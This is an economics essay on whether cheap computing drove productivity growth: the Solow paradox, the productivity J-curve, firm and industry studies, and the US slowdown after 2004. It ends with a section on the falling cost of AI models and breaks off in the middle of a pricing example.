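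Most importantly, the accounts hold everything else fixed, but other things would have been different without computers. Suppose an office spends $1,000 a year on a computer that adds $1,000 to its output. Without the computer, it might have spent the money on extra clerks, who would have added $900. The accounts attribute $1,000 of output to the computer, but without it the office's output would have been only $100 lower.

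Without computers, clerks could still do the office's work, though more slowly. But no number of clerks could design a modern chip or run a mobile phone network, and the loss there could be far larger than the rent on the machines. So the 0.9 points a year that Byrne and colleagues' figures imply may be higher or lower than what the economy would have lost without computing, depending on how much of computing's work people could have done in some other way.

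## Why did the gains arrive late, and did computers cause them?

In 1987 the MIT economist Robert Solow wrote in a book review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." He had noticed that productivity growth was slowing everywhere, even in Japan, while companies were buying computers. Economists call this the Solow paradox.

Economists using growth accounting did later find computers' contribution in the statistics, but the method assumes that the machines were worth their cost. It also can't explain why industries outside IT sped up only after 1995, some 40 years after companies began buying computers. To explain the delay, economists have turned to history and to records of individual companies.

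### The slow arrival of electric motors

The economic historian Paul David offered the best-known explanation for the delay. His *Computer and Dynamo* compares the computer to the dynamo, an electric generator.

Electric motors first drove factory machines in about 1883. By 1900 they still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* A steam-powered factory had one huge engine, which turned a steel shaft running the length of the building. Belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. Managers had to place machines where the shaft could reach them, and the whole system ran even if only a few machines were working.

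The first factory owners to electrify mostly replaced the steam engine with one big motor and kept the shaft that drove all the machines, which saved some fuel. The larger gains came once each machine had its own motor. Managers could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, use lighter single-story buildings, and stop one machine for repairs while the others kept running. These changes required new buildings, new machines and retrained workers, so an owner with a working steam plant had good reason to wait until it wore out.

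By 1929 electric motors supplied about 78% of factory power. In the 1920s, roughly 40 years after the first motors, TFP grew faster than it had in the 1910s in 13 of the 14 main branches of American manufacturing. Such a broad speedup suggests a common cause, and electricity is an obvious candidate, though other things also changed in the 1920s.

Business computers date from the early 1950s, so a 40-year delay like the motor's would put their payoff in the 1990s. David returned to the comparison in *Understanding the Digital Economy's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, about a decade after he first made it, when that payoff seemed to be under way. The match in timing is impressive, but the motor is only one earlier case, and nothing in its history makes 40 years the natural length of a delay.

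### General-purpose technologies

In 1995 Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg developed a theory of general-purpose technologies from cases like these. Such technologies are used across the economy, keep improving, and prompt further inventions in the industries that use them. Steam, electricity and computer chips are the usual examples.

Their theory explains why such a technology may spread too slowly. Suppose a better chip would cost $60 million to design, earn the chipmaker $40 million, and let a carmaker build safer brakes that earn another $40 million. The combined gains of $80 million exceed the cost, but the chipmaker would lose $20 million if it went ahead alone. The carmaker won't start designing brakes around a chip that may never exist. Both hold back, although both could profit if they agreed on how to share the cost.

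Such agreements are hard to reach when thousands of industries are involved. A large buyer can solve this problem by committing to purchases in advance, as the US military and space program did for early chips.

### The productivity J-curve

Complementary investment, meaning the training, reorganization and new processes a firm needs to benefit from a technology, can also distort the statistics. Suppose 100 employees at a company each produce $100,000 worth of goods a year. The company installs computers, and for two years ten employees redesign procedures and train their colleagues instead of making goods. Assume this work is worth what it costs, $1 million a year. The ten then return to making goods, and the new procedures make all 100 employees 5% more productive.

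| Year | Goods produced | Value of the reorganization | Total output | Growth in goods produced | Growth in total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $10.0 million | 0 | $10.0 million | | |
| 1 | $9.0 million | $1.0 million | $10.0 million | −10% | 0% |
| 2 | $9.0 million | $1.0 million | $10.0 million | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | $10.5 million | 0 | $10.5 million | +17% | +5% |
| 4 | $10.5 million | 0 | $10.5 million | 0% | 0% |

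Statisticians count the goods but mostly miss the reorganization, because they treat the ten employees' pay as an ordinary expense. Their figures show productivity falling 10% and later jumping 17%, when it was actually flat and then rose 5%. On a chart, measured productivity dips and then climbs above its starting point, roughly in the shape of a J.

The later rise in measured TFP is also misleading. The company put $2 million of work into the new procedures and gets back $0.5 million a year. Because statisticians did not record the $2 million as investment, they count the whole return on it as TFP growth.

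The distortion affects growth rates only while hidden investment is rising or falling relative to output. If the company kept ten people on this kind of work every year, the statistics would understate its output by a similar proportion each year, and its measured growth rate would be about right.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, applied this reasoning to the United States. After they adjusted for hidden investment connected with computer hardware and software, the level of TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than in the official figures, which means those figures had understated productivity growth up to then.

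Economists can't observe hidden investment directly, so they have inferred it from the stock market. If investors value companies with many computers at far more than the price of their buildings and machines, the difference may reflect procedures and skills missing from their accounts. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* cites an estimate that each dollar of computer hardware is associated with $10 of company value. But share prices also reflect market power and optimism, and investors were very optimistic about computers in the late 1990s.

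People can also use the J-curve to excuse any disappointing technology, because one that never raises productivity looks the same in its early years as one that eventually does. The rise in productivity growth between 1995 and 2004 supports the J-curve for computers. *From Augmentation to Reconstruction* (Rothschild, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) already applies the idea to AI, but nobody yet knows whether a similar rise will follow.

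### Companies that bought computers

If reorganization takes time, companies that bought computers should have gained slowly. Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt tested this in 2003 with data on 527 large American companies from 1987 to 1994. Over a single year, companies that added computers gained about as much output as the machines cost, but over five to seven years the gain was up to five times as large. They concluded that the extra came from complementary investments that companies made over those years. At the level of companies, then, computers seemed to return too much, which was the reverse of Solow's puzzle.

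American banks are an example of such a reorganization. Cash machines reduced the need for tellers in the 1980s. Personal computers let staff on the branch floor sell mortgages and insurance, which had been the branch manager's job, and let regional managers monitor the branches remotely. Banks then cut many managers at the branches and changed the jobs of most people who stayed.

Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen (2012), in *Americans Do IT Better*, looked for the effect of management by comparing companies within the same country. From 1980 to 1995, output per hour grew 2.3% a year in Europe and 1.3% in the United States, but after 1995 it grew faster in the United States. Productivity growth sped up about as much among European makers of chips and computers as among American ones. The gap opened in industries that use IT heavily, especially wholesale, retail and finance, even though European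 companies could buy the same computers at similar prices.

One explanation is that America is a better place to use computers, perhaps because competition is tougher or regulation lighter. Another is that American companies manage people differently. If the second is right, American companies in Europe should also get more out of computers than other companies there.

The researchers used British census records from 1995 to 2003 on more than 11,000 shops, offices and factories outside financial services. About 8% had American owners, 31% belonged to other multinationals and the rest were purely British. In their model, 1% more IT capital per worker raises output per worker by α + σ × O percent, where α is the basic effect of computers, O measures how a company manages its people, and σ measures how strongly management and computers reinforce each other. They estimated the effect separately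 for each type of owner.

The American-owned sites got significantly more output from extra IT than sites owned by other multinationals did, especially in the industries behind the American boom. They had no such advantage with buildings, materials or labor. They also had 52% more IT capital per employee than the average for their industry.

Bloom and colleagues followed British sites that changed hands to check whether American companies had simply bought ones that already used computers well. Before the takeover, the sites bought by American companies got no more from IT than the sites bought by other multinationals, but afterwards they got more.

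They then surveyed how companies in seven European countries hire, promote, reward and dismiss people. American companies rewarded good performers and removed poor ones more aggressively, and this accounted for most of their advantage with IT. I trust the takeover finding more than the management explanation, because the survey result comes from fewer companies than the British one and new owners change many things at once. Still, this evidence doesn't seem to show that computers raise productivity by themselves.

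### When chips stopped getting faster

Successful companies may buy more computers because they can afford to. *Moore's Law Goes Multicore* raises this objection to Brynjolfsson and Hitt's result. A later study tried to avoid the problem by examining the large programs that run a company's orders, stock and accounts. It found that performance improved when companies switched the software on, not when they bought it. Thompson objects that a company may choose to switch it on just as its sales are growing.

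He instead looked for a change that no company had chosen, and found one in the chip industry. In 2002 Intel expected its processors to reach 10 billion cycles a second. In October 2004 it gave up on a faster Pentium 4, and in May 2005 it began selling processors with two cores, which mainly helped programs that could divide their work between the cores.

Programs can differ greatly in how much they speed up on extra cores. The statistics program Stata ran its typical command 2.7 times as fast on eight cores as on one, even after its makers had rewritten it for multicore machines. One command ran 6.5 times as fast and another only 1.2 times.

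Thompson asked about 300 computer scientists how well each kind of software divided its work, and about a fifth replied. He combined their ratings with records of the software used at 6,600 Swedish workplaces and with company accounts for 2001 to 2007. Companies had chosen their software before the change, for unrelated reasons, and few could switch quickly because one kind of software often can't do another's job. For example, presentation software can't replace a customer database.

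*The Economic Impact of Moore's Law* (2023), MIT's public summary of the study, reports that companies with ill-suited software gained much less from later chips. The figures below come from the early draft, which Thompson marked as preliminary, so the final ones may differ. Until 2005, companies with well-suited software were no more productive than the others. From 2005 to 2007, their TFP grew about 0.75 percentage points a year faster for each standard deviation in the software score, roughly the typical distance between a company and the average. When Thompson ran the same test with 2002 as the date of the change, he found no effect.

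This is the closest thing to an experiment in the literature on computers and productivity. The gains appeared almost at once, but this still fits the J-curve, because the companies probably didn't have to reorganize anything when the programs they already used ran faster.

The size of the effect is a reason for caution, though, because it is larger than the 0.64 points a year that all of IT added to US labor productivity growth after 2004. Only about 35% of the sample had complete enough accounts to use, and the score doesn't account for how much a company relies on each program. Companies with well-suited software were also smaller, so the score may partly reflect some other difference between these companies and the rest.

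### What ten times the computing buys

Thompson later worked with Shuning Ge and Gabriel Manso on fields where performance is easier to measure than in a company. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* compares results in five fields with the computing power used to achieve them. Chess and Go players measure skill in Elo points, and the paper puts the gap between a master and a grandmaster at about 480 points.

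| Field | Gain from 10 times the computing | Share of variation in results that computing explains | Yearly growth in computing used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% | 38% |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% | 95% |
| Temperature forecasts, 3 days ahead | Error smaller by 0.33°F | 94% | 51% |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points on a 100-point scale | 87% | 145% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | Drilling success up 43 percentage points | 85% | 70% |

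Each further cut of a third of a degree in forecast error takes another tenfold increase in computing, so the pace of progress depends on how fast computing grows. At 51% growth a year, the US weather service gets ten times the computing about every 5.6 years. Eight such increases between 1972 and 2017 should have reduced the error of a three-day forecast by about 2.7°F, and the actual drop was from 5.8°F to 3.0°F. If computing had grown only 10% a year, each third of a degree would have taken 24 years.

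Weather forecasters divide the atmosphere into blocks, and halving each block's length, width and height takes eight times the computation.

The percentages in the table are weaker evidence of cause than they look, because computing and performance both rose for decades, and any two things that rise steadily will match closely on a chart. Thompson and his co-authors rely instead on experiments within each field. For example, before the weather service asks for a faster computer, it can let a one-hour forecast run for two hours and check whether the result improves. Such tests are convincing evidence that computing helps, but they don't establish how much of the past improvement came from it.

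In chess, for example, the table leaves only 12% for everything other than computing power, including better methods. Yet the paper also cites a test indicating that a modern chess program on a single 1994 personal computer would have played at the level of world champion Garry Kasparov. IBM needed a supercomputer to beat him in 1997.

Some of the data are also thin. The protein figures rest on five systems, because only five of about 200 papers gave enough information to work out how much computing was used. The oil result covers only BP. It implies that the drilling success rate would fall 14 percentage points a year without more computing, and that BP's extra computing added back only about 10. The success rate could not have fallen 4 points a year for two decades, so one of the two estimates is probably off.

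Better results also need to have a large economic value to raise growth noticeably. The paper values all US weather forecasts at about $41 billion a year in 2021 dollars, less than 0.2% of GDP.

### The missing gains in factories

The strongest evidence against the idea that computers caused the gains comes from American manufacturing. In *Return of the Solow Paradox?*, Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2014) compared 387 industries from 1980 to 2009 to see whether output per worker rose faster in those that put a larger share of their investment into computers.

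Industries that invested more in computers had larger gains, by about 10% per decade for each standard deviation of computer investment. But almost all of this difference came from the industries that make computers. Among the other 359 industries, the advantage of heavy computer users peaked at a few percent in the late 1990s and was gone by 2009.

Another measure comes from a census survey of 17 technologies, such as robots and computer-controlled machine tools. Industries that used these technologies raised output per worker faster than others until about 1999. But in the 1990s their output fell relative to other industries, and their employment fell even more. If output drops 10% and employment drops 15%, output per worker rises about 6% even though the industry is producing less.

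Computers that cut costs should let an industry lower its prices and sell more. Acemoglu and colleagues instead found falls in both the dollar value and the measured quantity of sales, and concluded that no simple explanation fits. If customers bought only a little more when prices fell, the dollar value would fall but the quantity would not. Improvements in quality that statisticians missed could explain the fall in measured quantity, but not the fall in dollars. Both explanations could be true, however, and imports may also have taken some of the sales.

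The comparison may have missed some of the gains from computers. It compares industries with each other, so it can't detect any gain that all of them shared, as Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge. It also leaves out shops, warehouses and offices, where Bloom and colleagues found the gap between America and Europe. But an earlier study also found the IT gains of the 1990s in manufacturing, so this omission may not be enough to explain the result.

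Acemoglu and colleagues found that computer investment from 1977 and 1982 predicted productivity growth in the 1990s better than investment from 2002 and 2007 did. They ran this comparison to check whether their measure was out of date, but the result also fits the idea that computers take ten years or more to raise productivity, though the gains were small.

A gain at one company can also be offset by a loss at another, leaving the industry's total unchanged. Suppose one of two rival suppliers uses computers to win a tenth of the other's customers. Its sales per worker rise and its rival's fall, but the industry's total output stays the same. Brynjolfsson and Hitt, who used company data, would find a gain, while Acemoglu and colleagues, who used industry data, would find none. It is unclear how much of the company evidence this explains, but it is a good reason not to measure economic growth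 by adding up company gains.

### Computers, managers or competition?

Retail and wholesale contributed a great deal to the boom of the 1990s, and some economists give most of the credit to managers and competition. The McKinsey Global Institute, the consulting firm's research arm, argued in 2001 that much of the gain in retail came from Walmart's better methods and from rivals that had to copy them or lose customers. Europe had the same computers but grew more slowly, which supports this view.

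The usual reply is that Walmart's methods depended on computers. The company tracked what each store sold and restocked accordingly, which would have been impossible on paper at that scale. Bloom and colleagues say retailing has changed from moving boxes to trading information, as shops match their goods to demand almost continuously.

If management and computers reinforce each other, there may be no correct way to divide the credit. Suppose new computers alone would raise a store's output by 2%, new management alone would also raise it by 2%, and the two together raise it by 10%. The remaining 6% requires both, so an economist who estimates what the store would lose without the computers will credit them with about 8%. The same calculation for the new management also gives about 8%.

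## Why did growth slow after 2004 while computing kept getting cheaper?

Output per hour in American businesses grew 3.26% a year between 1995 and 2004, but only 1.44% a year over the next decade. In *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*, Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016) calculate that business output in 2015 would have been 24% larger if the faster pace had lasted. Computers kept improving after 2004, so the slowdown is probably the hardest historical fact to explain for anyone who credits growth to cheap computing.

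The 2008 financial crisis cannot be the main cause, because growth had already slowed by 2007. Chance is also an unlikely cause. *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown* (Syverson, 2016) compared quarterly growth before and after 2004 and found that a gap this large would appear only about 1% of the time if the underlying growth rate had not changed.

### Cheaper, but more slowly

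After 2004 the price of computing kept falling, but about half as fast as before. The table shows the yearly change in the quality-adjusted price of the IT that businesses buy. The corrected rows use price indexes from independent research instead of the official ones for computers and communications equipment.

| % a year | 1978–1995 | 1995–2004 | 2004–2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of all IT, official | −2.2 | −6.1 | −1.4 |
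| Price of all IT, corrected | −4.4 | −9.2 | −4.4 |
| Price of computers, official | −14.6 | −19.3 | −6.6 |
| Price of computers, corrected | −19.0 | −27.3 | −18.6 |
| Labor productivity growth | 1.50 | 3.26 | 1.44 |

Labor productivity growth rose and fell with the speed at which computing prices declined, roughly as growth accounting predicts when companies keep their computing budgets steady. But three periods are too few to prove the link, and the causation could partly run the other way, since booming sales pay for faster chip development.

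IT investment also shifted toward software and away from computers, the product that was getting cheaper fastest. Software rose from 39% of IT investment in 1995–2004 to 48% in 2004–2014, while computers fell from 21% to 15%. Software prices fell less than 1% a year after 2004, even after Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf adjust for likely errors.

This accounts for a good part of the slowdown. In the accounts of Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, labor productivity growth fell by 1.50 percentage points after 2004, and the contribution from using and making IT fell by 0.86 points. Growth in TFP outside the IT industries fell by another 0.84 points. (Together these come to more than 1.50 because a few smaller items, such as a more educated workforce, pushed the other way.)

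### A smaller weight in the economy

By most measures, IT's weight in the economy also shrank.

| Measure | Before the boom | During the boom | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of private business income paid to computers | 3.7% | 4.3% | 3.0% (latest) |
| IT as a share of business investment | 23.6% (1978–1995) | 30.7% (1995–2004) | 29.3% (2004–2014) |
| US production of computers and communications equipment as a share of business output | | 2.9% (late 1990s) | 0.5% (2014) |

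The income shares in the top row are from Jones and Tonetti, and the rest are from Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf. Jones showed the income share in his May 2026 talk and said falling prices had outweighed the spread of computers.

Companies' gain from using IT fell by 54%, from 0.78 to 0.36 percentage points a year. The fall in IT capital's share of income explains less than half of that drop. Even if the share had fallen from 4.3% to 3.0% by 2012, which it probably had not, that alone would have cut the gain by 30%. Slower growth in the amount of IT capital must explain the rest.

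The collapse in domestic production matters more for the gains from making IT. Suppose the makers of computers and communications equipment raise their TFP by 15% a year. This adds about 0.44 percentage points to the country's growth when they produce 2.9% of business output, but less than 0.08 points when they produce 0.5%. The official figures probably overstate the collapse, because a company that designs a device in California and has it made in Asia often counts as a wholesaler. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel think that correcting this would not change the trend.

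The move of factories abroad cannot explain why other countries slowed, including several that never made many computers. Syverson finds that labor productivity growth fell in 29 of 30 countries, mostly rich ones, between 1995–2004 and 2005–2014, from an average of 2.58% a year to 1.38%. Spain was the only exception.

### Gordon's one-time changes

Robert Gordon argues that computers brought a one-time change in how people work, and that this change was nearly complete by 2004. Offices replaced typewriters and filing cabinets with computers, shops installed bar-code scanners, banks installed cash machines, and companies moved their catalogs and orders online. Smartphones and streaming came later, but in his view they did more for leisure than for work. He sees the boom of 1995–2004 as an interruption of a slow period that began in the 1970s.

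Suppose email saves a clerk one hour in an eight-hour day. Doing the same work in seven hours raises output per hour by 14%. The next computer may send each message ten times as fast, but this saves only seconds because email has already saved the hour. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, gives a similar example of a researcher who no longer needs to visit a library to find a source.

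On this view, the boom raised the level of productivity but not its long-run growth rate. Output per hour grew 1.76 percentage points a year faster in 1995–2004 than before, which left it about 17% higher after nine years than it would otherwise have been. Growth then returned to its old rate. TFP growth followed this pattern closely, at 0.53% a year before the boom, 1.82% during it and 0.49% after it.

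The pattern across industries also supports Gordon. Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf note that companies along the chain from factory to shop had already used IT to cut inventories, waste and staff. Wholesale and retail trade, which had gained a great deal from these changes, subtracted from the country's TFP growth after 2004. About two-thirds of industries had slower TFP growth in 2004–2013 than in the boom.

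Azar makes a similar argument about miniaturization, which he thinks had ended by about 2005. He says this explains a large part of the slowdown, but his own estimates suggest a smaller role. He attributes 14% of productivity growth to miniaturization. Even if that share applied to the boom's TFP growth of 1.82%, losing all of it would lower TFP growth by about 0.26 percentage points, a fifth of the actual fall.

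One objection to Gordon is that a big technology can produce several waves of gains. Syverson points out that electricity and the internal combustion engine both did. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel similarly suggested in 2013 that mobile devices and constant connection might produce gains after a delay, as the personal computer had.

For the rest of that decade, Gordon's pessimism looked right. Among the forecasts that Byrne, Oliner and Sichel collected in 2012 and 2013, Gordon expected labor productivity to grow 1.55% a year, and the other four forecasters expected between 1.8% and 2.1%. The BLS figure for 2007 to 2019 is 1.5%. (That period begins before the forecasts, so the comparison is a rough one.)

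Another objection is that the boom may owe something to demand. Equitable Growth's *Must-read*, a comment on the work of Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf, argues that 1995–2004 was the only one of four decades with sustained strong demand, and also the only one with fast growth in what the economy could produce. The comment finds a 50–50 or 70–30 split between technology and demand more believable than a 95–5 split. It gives no estimate to back those numbers, but strong demand and fast growth did occur together. When customers are plentiful and workers scarce, companies have more reason to buy machines and reorganize. If that happened after 1995, part of the boom would have ended when demand weakened, even if computing kept getting cheaper.

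### Did the statistics miss the growth?

The slowdown after 2004 may be only a measurement error. Official price indexes miss some of the improvement in computers, so statisticians record too little output.

Some of the errors in official computer prices are large. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel find that Intel's chips improved by about 30% a year on standard tests between 2001 and 2012, although the BLS index for processors had almost stopped falling by the end of that period. The official price of storage equipment fell 12% a year between 1993 and 2014, while the price per gigabyte of a hard disk fell 35% a year. From 2010, the official price of a personal computer moved almost exactly with the average price in the shops, which, taken literally, would mean that PCs did not improve for years.

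Imports explain part of the problem. According to Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf, imports rose from 50% to 90% of the computers Americans bought. Statisticians track domestic and imported prices in separate indexes, so neither index records the saving when a company switches to a cheaper imported machine.

Mismeasurement can explain the slowdown only if statisticians missed more growth after 2004 than before. Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf tested this by applying the same corrections to every period. Better price indexes for computers, communications equipment and chips add 0.27 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth in 1995–2004 but only 0.13 points afterwards. The correction shrank even though the errors in some prices got worse, because Americans were making far fewer of those products.

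Corrections for software, specialized equipment and spending on things like training and reorganization raise growth by 0.49 points during the boom and 0.18 points after it, which makes the slowdown about 0.3 points larger. Other corrections, for internet speed, online shopping, globalization and oil and gas drilling, offset about 0.2 points of that, so the corrected slowdown is slightly worse than the official one.

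Errors in chip prices have little effect on GDP because most chips go into other products, and GDP counts only the finished products. If chips are better than the index shows, chipmakers contributed more to growth and computer makers less, but the total stays the same. The errors change the total only through exports and imports of chips, which roughly balance for the United States.

Correcting the price of equipment also has little effect on TFP, because it changes inputs as well as output. Suppose investment is 20% of a country's output, capital earns 33% of its income, and statisticians understate investment growth by 1 percentage point a year.

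1. True output then grows 0.20 points a year faster than the official figure.
2. In the long run the stock of capital grows 1 point faster too, which adds 0.33 points to capital's contribution.
3. True TFP growth is therefore 0.13 points *lower* than the official figure.

Better measurement of computers can raise measured TFP growth at first, because it raises measured output before it raises the measured capital stock. But it is unlikely to uncover much hidden TFP growth.

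The shift toward services such as health care, where output is hard to measure, seems to explain little of the slowdown. Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf recalculated TFP growth with each industry's weight fixed at its 1987 value and found almost the same slowdown. Growth also fell in industries that statisticians measure fairly well, including manufacturing, utilities and retail.

### What free services are worth

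Economists estimate the value of free online services that GDP leaves out by asking people how much they would have to be paid to give one up.

In one set of experiments, Erik Brynjolfsson and his co-authors offered people different sums to stay off Facebook for a month. Some participants had to leave if they took the money, which gave them a reason to answer honestly. The median user wanted $40 to $50 a month, according to Marginal Revolution's *The value of Facebook and other digital services* (2018). In surveys without real money, the median user wanted much more to give up other services for a year: $17,530 for search engines, $8,414 for email and $3,648 for digital maps, according to MIT Sloan.

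The Marginal Revolution post describes the search figure as hard to believe. The three sums support that doubt, since they add up to nearly $30,000, about 70% of the average American's disposable income in 2015. People may be thinking of the job they would lose without email, or they may name a high price for anything they would hate to lose.

*GDP-B* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2023) uses such answers to estimate that Facebook added between 0.05 and 0.11 percentage points a year to the growth of Americans' well-being from its launch in 2004 to 2017. The upper estimate adds up to 1.54 points over the period, which Charles Hulten, who proved the theorem on industry gains, called "too large to be ignored" in Axios' *The global push to reinvent GDP* (2019). The estimate for better smartphones is about 0.63 points a year, but it comes from a study of phone cameras in a Dutch university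 laboratory and may not apply to Americans in general.

The smartphone estimate alone equals about 40% of the slowdown, and Byrne and Corrado's estimate for digital services is about as large. But consumers also gained far more than they paid from earlier inventions, and GDP left those gains out too. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they cannot correct for past omissions such as radio and television, because nobody ran the experiments. Statisticians were also slow to count new products in the past, adding video recorders and cell phones to the consumer price index about a decade after they appeared, when their prices had already fallen by about 80%. A measure that adds the uncounted gains of the 2010s but not those of the 1990s cannot show whether growth slowed.

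Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf also argue that most of these gains do not belong in business output at all. When a family buys a soccer ball and plays with it for a year, most of the enjoyment comes from the family's own time, and GDP counts only the ball. Watching a free video is similar, as was watching free television in 1960. Brynjolfsson and colleagues largely accept this, and say it is why economists need a measure of well-being alongside GDP. The two groups disagree less than it first appears, because the first is studying how much companies produce for sale per hour of work and the second is studying how well people live.

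### Syverson's tests

Syverson estimated that the slowdown reduced US output in 2015 by about $2.7 trillion, or $8,400 a person. If mismeasurement explains the slowdown, most of that sum must be output that official statistics missed, and it must come from gains that did not exist in 2004.

He collected published estimates of what the internet is worth to users beyond what they pay. Most came to less than 5% of the missing output. He then built the most generous estimate he could, using a method by the economists Austan Goolsbee and Peter Klenow that counts the time people spend online.

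1. The average person had 10.8 hours of leisure a day. At the average after-tax wage of $21.90 an hour, that is worth about $86,300 a year.
2. Adding disposable income of $42,100 gives a total of $128,400.
3. Goolsbee and Klenow's highest estimate puts the value of the internet at 3% of this total, or about $3,850 a person.
4. About 80% of people had broadband at home, which makes $990 billion for the country.
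5. In 2004 only 12% had it. Subtracting the gain they already enjoyed leaves $842 billion of new value.

That is less than a third of the missing $2.7 trillion, even with every leisure hour valued at a full wage. NBER's *Estimating Consumer Welfare Gains from Free Online Services*, a more recent survey, reports that ten digital goods are worth $1.29 trillion a year to Americans. This is still less than half of the missing output, and some of the gain must date from before 2004.

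Syverson also looked at companies that make digital products, whose inflation-adjusted output grew about 1.6-fold between 2004 and 2015. To fill the gap, their output would have had to grow about 4.8-fold and their prices to fall 65% instead of 15%.

Across about 25 countries, Syverson found little evidence that the slowdown was larger in those that use or make more digital goods. It should have been larger there if digital goods hid the growth. The size of the slowdown was unrelated to the share of homes with broadband and only weakly related to the share of the economy that produces IT, and most of that weak relationship came from Ireland.

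This result is evidence against the idea that free online services hid the growth, and also against Gordon's explanation. If the slowdown came from the end of a computer boom, we would expect it to be larger in countries that had relied more on computers. The evidence against Gordon is weaker, because home broadband is only a rough measure of how companies used computers. Still, something that had little to do with computing may have slowed many rich countries at the same time.

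### When software protects the leaders

Cheap computing may have slowed growth by helping a few companies pull so far ahead that their rivals stopped trying to catch up. Maarten De Ridder, an economist at the London School of Economics, argues that because software has a high fixed cost and a low marginal cost, a company that uses it well can spend more up front and then produce each unit more cheaply than its rivals.

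Suppose software cuts a leading company's cost per unit from $10 to $8, while its rival still pays $10. The leader wins customers and grows, so average productivity rises. The rival considers developing a better version that buyers would value 10% more. Against another company with costs of $10, it could charge up to $11 and earn $1 a unit. But the leader can drop its price to $8, and buyers will then pay at most $8.80 for the better version. The rival would lose $1.20 on every sale, so it does not do the research.

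In De Ridder's model, which he fits to data on French and American companies, the spread of software first raises productivity but later slows its growth because fewer companies enter markets and innovate.

Philippe Aghion, Peter Klenow and their co-authors get a similar pattern from a different mechanism. They suppose that IT makes it cheaper to run many product lines at once, as when a retail chain uses one computer system for 1,000 stores instead of 100. The most efficient companies expand into new lines, which temporarily raises growth. Eventually these companies compete with one another, which lowers their profit on each line and gives them less reason to improve their products.

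Like Gordon's account, these models explain both the boom and the slowdown with one cause. They also fit some other facts. Syverson found that measured national income has exceeded measured output since 1998, and that unusually high profits, not wages, account for the extra income. His 2018 talk, *Why Is Productivity Growth Slow?*, lists concentrated benefits, and the effort companies waste on grabbing or guarding them, as one of four possible explanations for slow growth.

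The models show only that software could have produced the slowdown. High profits can also come from lower interest rates, weaker unions or better products. And if software were the main cause, Syverson's comparison of countries should have found some sign that those with more IT slowed more. The best evidence would come from individual industries. If software was the main cause, the slowdown should be worst in industries where one or two software-heavy companies pulled away from the rest and new companies stopped entering.

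### Which explanations survive

Mismeasurement is the weakest explanation of the slowdown. Computing probably raised living standards more after 2004 than GDP shows. But statisticians missed gains before 2004 too, and the corrections economists can make consistently over time do not remove the slowdown.

Slower price declines and IT's smaller weight together explain most of the 0.86 points of the slowdown that come directly from making and using IT. The other half of the slowdown, in industries that mainly use computers, is harder to explain. The end of one-time gains from reorganizing around computers, the strength of leading companies and weaker demand could all have contributed. These causes can also work together. For example, a retailer might make a one-time gain by reorganizing, then be so far ahead that its rivals stop investing. Nobody has convincingly estimated how much each cause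 matters.

These explanations have different implications for the claim that cheaper computing produces lasting growth. If Gordon is right, cheaper computing sustains growth only if people keep finding new uses as valuable as email or the bar-code scanner. If computing's shrinking share of spending matters most, computing adds less and less to growth as it gets cheaper, unless companies find enough new uses to keep their spending up. If De Ridder is right, cheap computing can eventually reduce growth, and whether it does may depend on how easily new companies can get the leaders' software and compete with them. A fall in demand would be the most hopeful cause, since it would leave the technology's potential intact.

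## Is AI getting cheaper in the same way?

By most estimates, the price of AI is falling faster than the price of computers ever did. Smaller transistors made computing cheaper, but most of the fall in the price of AI seems to come from better methods, which get the same answer from fewer calculations. Estimates of the decline range from about 40% to more than 90% a year, depending on what researchers count as the same product. The lowest are below the 52% a year by which computer prices fell between 1985 and 1995.

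### The cheapest way to reach a score

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, summarize a study by the research group Epoch AI. It covers five benchmarks, or standard tests for AI models, in math, science and games of skill such as chess. Over three years, the lowest cost of reaching a given score fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell more slowly for games (7- to 10-fold a year) than for math (16- to 19-fold). Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, dates this pace from 2023, but coarser evidence extends it back to 2021, when OpenAI fully released GPT-3.

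By the same figures, AI has become cheaper six times as fast as computing, four times as fast as DNA sequencing and 18 times as fast as lithium batteries. These ratios seem to compare exponential rates, which would mean that the cost of AI halves about every three months and the cost of computing about every 19 months.

The cost of reaching a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year. Two years later it falls 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to offer a capability can charge extra for it until rivals catch up.

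In January 2025, OpenAI released a version of its o3 model that could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question, about 725 times less. Over 18 months, the average rate of 13-fold a year would have produced only a 47-fold fall, while the early rate would have produced a fall of about 650-fold. Because the example is much closer to the early rate, it is a poor guide to how fast costs fall for capabilities that have been around for a while.

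Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *The Price of Progress* when they sorted models by their score on the same exam. The cost of matching the best group of models fell 31-fold a year, but the cost of matching the weakest fell only 1.7-fold, barely faster than AI chips alone are improving. The price of a new capability may fall very quickly for a short time, then at roughly the rate at which hardware improves.

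### Why the estimates differ

Suppose a company sells model A, which scores 60 on some test, for $10 per million tokens. Six months later it adds model B, which scores 80 and also costs $10, and model C, which scores 60 and costs $1. The price of A stays the same.

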